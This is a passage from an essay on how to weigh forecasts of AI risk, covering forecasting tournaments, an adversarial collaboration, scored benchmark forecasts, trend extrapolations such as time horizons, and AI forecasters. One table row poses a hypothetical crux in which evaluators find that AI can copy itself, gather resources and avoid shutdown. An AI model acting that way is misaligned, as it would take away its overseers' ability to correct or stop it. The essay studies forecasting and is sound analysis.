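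A danger that arrives late would also produce the pattern that Karger and his colleagues found. A researcher who expects AI to stay controllable until it far exceeds human ability, perhaps in the 2040s, should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100, even if she is unbiased. The proponents' overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, because it is a mistake about what those people think. It suggests that the proponents assumed more agreement than there was, which is a reason to doubt their judgment of other people's opinions and perhaps a weaker reason to doubt their judgment of AI.

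Whether the two groups as a whole disagree more about later dates also depends on the measure. The gap between their median forecasts of AI extinction grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. But the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100. By ratio, they disagree most about the nearest date, although a forecaster risks little embarrassment by giving a probability as low as 0.02 percent.

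Selection may explain part of the difference between the groups' initial forecasts. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI. If worried experts were more likely to take part, their median forecast overstates how worried experts are in general. But some may have joined the movement because the arguments about AI risk had already convinced them. The experts also didn't just repeat the movement's views. Their median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55 percent, more than five times what Toby Ord, a philosopher well known in the movement, had estimated for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, a broader category that includes extinction. Nor can selection explain why people didn't change their minds after hearing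 the other side.

Dropout might help explain why neither side persuaded the other. By the end, 51 percent of the experts had left, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the superforecasters had fewer specialists to learn from, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed. A participant who had suggested this explanation later said that other reasons mattered more, such as biases on both sides. He also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

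Several participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One recalled that his teammates were mostly a dozen anonymous usernames, and that comments took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb unfamiliar arguments about extinction in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If they are right, better discussion should bring people's views closer together, which one can test.

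Even excellent discussion might not bring people to agreement if they start from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they started with the same probabilities and their current ones are common knowledge between them. But an unprecedented event has no past cases that would lead people to start with the same probabilities.

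Under Bayes' rule, two people who start with different probabilities can move further apart even when they agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is. To update, you multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a skeptic starts at 0.1 percent and a worried researcher at 25 percent, and they agree that a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 5. The skeptic moves to about 0.5 percent and the researcher to about 63 percent, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 62.

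The XPT results fit this explanation fairly well. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so the disagreement probably isn't only about AI. But even if the two sides have different starting points, each should still ask why its own is better.

### Predicting the world or predicting forecasters

In the XPT, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median of 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the whole group. Hadshar cites evidence that people with this skill also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. If the same is true of long-range questions, the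 lower estimates deserve more weight.

Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may only reflect knowing what their friends think.

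Forecasters can also score well without any special insight, simply by assuming that others think as they do, as people often do. On that assumption, a forecaster who gives extinction a 0.4 percent chance will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, while one who gives it 20 percent will be far off for both groups. Even if the real risk were 10 percent, someone who predicted both medians exactly would get a perfect score. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

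When Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, they argued that it would be worth having even if it brought only modest gains, and only in planning one to five years ahead. They did not need to show that it could settle a dispute about 2100, which is a much stronger claim. Short-run accuracy didn't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that it had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

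### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tested the complaint about thin discussion with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study. The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. For this second group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the researchers picked people for disagreeing, neither group's median represents a wider population.

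The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which the two tried to summarize each other's views. Skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring,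 just after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A critic could still say that people can repeat an argument without absorbing it, or that the participants needed more time. Karger answers that there's no evidence they would have agreed after 1,000 hours, which is true, but nobody has tried it. People do sometimes change their minds in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

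The two sides also worked with the researchers to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They came up with about 250 ideas, turned the best into questions about events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux involves an event that is reasonably likely as well as important, because a very unlikely event probably won't happen and so won't change anyone's mind. The table gives median answers for some of the most informative questions.

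| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned, skeptics) | Chance of AI catastrophe if it does (concerned, skeptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% |
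| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to the question about evaluators, such as the research group METR, to narrow the gap between the two sides the most. For a typical pair of opponents, it would shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Several popular topics mattered even less. Learning whether US economic growth averages 4 percent, or whether the government requires testing before AI systems are deployed, would not have changed the median person's forecast on either side.

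Part of the reason is arithmetic. If your beliefs are consistent, your current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Someone at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance of ever moving to 1 percent, so a confident skeptic can't consistently expect to be persuaded, however open-minded. Much could also happen between 2030 and 2100 that no early question can capture.

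The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new. That's reasonable, but it means each side's best available evidence was partly a forecast of opinion, as in reciprocal scoring.

The groups agreed more about the very long run. Both gave around a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics 30 percent, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. This category is much broader than existential catastrophe, so the similar forecasts don't show that the groups agreed about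 that risk. But timing was clearly a large part of the dispute. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

These dates reflected different ideas about which past cases are relevant. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. One commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no historical example to cite. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably weak. Both groups used base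 rates but disagreed about which one applies to AI. Forecasters get little practice at making that choice from questions that close within a few months.

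## What the scored forecasts show about whom to believe

Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its scores in September 2025. On four AI questions, both groups had given the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

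| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but how much that should count depends on how independent the outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the ratios multiply to about 65, and someone who began with no preference between the two sets of probabilities should now be more than 98 percent confident in the experts' set. But independence would also mean that the experts gave all four outcomes together about a 1 in 500 chance and the superforecasters 1 in 32,000, and it's hard to believe that either group thought that.

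A forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four. If those misses reflect a single surprise, they should count as only one ratio, between 2.2 and 3.7, which leaves our neutral observer 68 to 79 percent confident in the experts' probabilities. That range is probably closer to the truth, although the Olympiad result came almost three years after the tournament and may be partly a second surprise.

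The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected more change, rather than because they understood AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Anyone who always predicted faster progress than the superforecasters would have beaten them on AI and lost to them on hydrogen and carbon capture. Two climate questions are too few to confirm this explanation, and specialists in hydrogen are mostly not specialists in language models. But people may well expect a lot from the technology they chose to work on, and that improves their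 scores only when the technology advances quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

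The next batch of XPT questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If he has, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely have sometimes made good one-year forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of these people had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media.

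| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
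| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent. The largest error was on revenue, which grew nearly fivefold when many respondents expected it to double or triple, as it had before.

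Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress toward HLMI. As in the XPT, then, short-run accuracy is little help in judging who is right about 2050.

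LEAP's panel did worse on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports late-2025 forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the jump in ability was smaller than it looked, because 33 percent meant solving 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved 3 between them. When the panel's experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress, and so far that has usually been the right direction.

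*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider range of forecasts with what happened. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's comparison is not neutral, because he chose which forecasts to include and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he includes his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel predicted, but the actual score was 94 percent by September. He had split the difference between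 an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts became more accurate. Kahneman and Klein's conditions allow for this kind of learning, which took him only months.

Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but not about the economy. Most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

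### Dates for mathematical research

Some of the milestones in the researchers' surveys have now arrived, so we can begin to score those forecasts too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents when 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six included proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median researcher in a further survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054.

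AI seems to have solved an important open problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of others. That same month, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. The best system solved nine problems, and together the five systems solved all ten. The graders were less impressed by the writing, and judged that only four of the ten solutions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cited earlier work adequately.

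A median date of 2054 allows for an earlier result, so one early result doesn't prove that the researchers' probabilities were bad. Forecasts with shorter horizons weren't much better. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5 percent chance of it happening that year. He calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where methods that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts that are too slow.

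Moving every date in the surveys 28 years earlier would be a mistake, though, because developers can train a model on mathematics and code by automatically checking its answers, and much other work offers no such check. A researcher who was badly wrong about theorems could reasonably keep her date for surgeons, but she should be less sure of it, since she presumably used similar judgment for both.

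### Trend models and their revisions

If extending a trend does at least as well as most individuals, perhaps we should trust explicit models over anyone's judgment. The data series that people extend most often is METR's "time horizon" (unrelated to the forecast horizon), which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI model completes about half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. As *METR Time Horizons* explains, an update with longer tasks then showed much faster growth. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, takes a little over six doublings, which is more than three and a half years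 at the old rate and less than two at the new one.

Extrapolating a trend takes judgment about which stretch of the data to extend and when to abandon it. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but she may have been wrong to doubt that forecast.

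The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds trends like these into a model of how AI speeds up its own development. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, and the figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Still, the error compares well with those in most of the forecasts above, and it was in the opposite direction, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

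The group's dates have moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also conceded that relying on METR's time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any would.

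The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model from less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by then was less than 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

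A consistent forecaster can make large revisions when something surprises her, but nobody should be able to predict their direction. All three of these updates moved the dates earlier, which is only weak evidence that the group reacts too slowly, because three coin tosses come out the same a quarter of the time and the group had previously moved its dates later. Consistency also limits how much a forecaster should move in total. If she starts at probability p and keeps revising until the answer is known, the squares of her changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50 percent, that is 0.25, the same as a single jump to certainty. Moving from 50 to 80 percent and back, twice, adds up to 0.36 before the question has closed. One such total could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeded the expected total would be reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project has made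 too few revisions, on questions that are still open, for anyone to tell whether it does this.

A better reason to be cautious about the November dates comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. So the most important input to an explicit model was an expert judgment about evidence that outsiders can't see, and nobody has had much chance to practice that kind of judgment.

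Lifland and colleagues then kept their old model, selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median date of February 2027. That is the right procedure if the model is sound, but when something happens that a model gave a very low probability, either the model or the estimate of what happened may be wrong. They looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the revision doesn't depend only on the filtered simulations. However, several of these methods also rely on recent data from Anthropic.

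A trend can also be accurate and measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has found a similar weakness in its own tests. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is Hogarth's problem again, since lessons from tasks with checkable answers may not apply to other tasks. But Naam could object only because the forecasters had published their assumptions, and he couldn't have examined a researcher's gut feeling that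 AGI is 20 years away in the same way.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now rival skilled human forecasters on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the two in July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. A contest against current human forecasters avoids that problem. In one, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

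AI forecasting systems can answer thousands of questions and get feedback on all of them, which no human can match. But the feedback comes from questions that close soon, so their scores are no better evidence of accuracy about 2100 than a superforecaster's are. They have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

### Whether long-run probabilities should count at all

The scored forecasts give more reason to believe specialists who track their own accuracy, with their forecasts checked against a trend, than superforecasters with no particular knowledge of AI, at least about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. This doesn't extend to specialists in general, who sometimes only tied with other forecasters and were wrong about green technology. Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy but doesn't remove errors that nearly everyone shares.

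Scored forecasts are much less useful for deciding whom to believe about extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. One can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, a well-tested theory, or the forecaster's skill. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting a unique event. Scores published since then support the last point, because people with very different views of the long-run risk were equally accurate in the short run. Even Karger and colleagues, who want to improve such forecasts, wrote in 2022 that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that anyone could act on.

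The usual reply is Grace's point that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that ignores these probabilities and does nothing about the risk is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments can choose measures, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, that are worthwhile under many assumptions. But other measures, such as a long pause in AI development, are hard to justify unless the risk is substantial.

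How much the exact probability of extinction from AI matters depends on the cost of the precaution being considered. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a precaution that would halve the risk is worth taking if it costs less than half the probability of extinction multiplied by the value of what would be lost. That limit is 0.19 percent of the loss using the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, and 1.5 percent using the experts' median of 3 percent. Both medians support a precaution that costs 0.1 percent, and neither supports one that costs 5 percent. A government would need to know which group is right only for precautions between the two limits, and forecasters' scores on questions about benchmarks or the price of hydrogen can't show which group that is. The government would also need to know that the precaution really halves the risk, and nobody has practice estimating that either.
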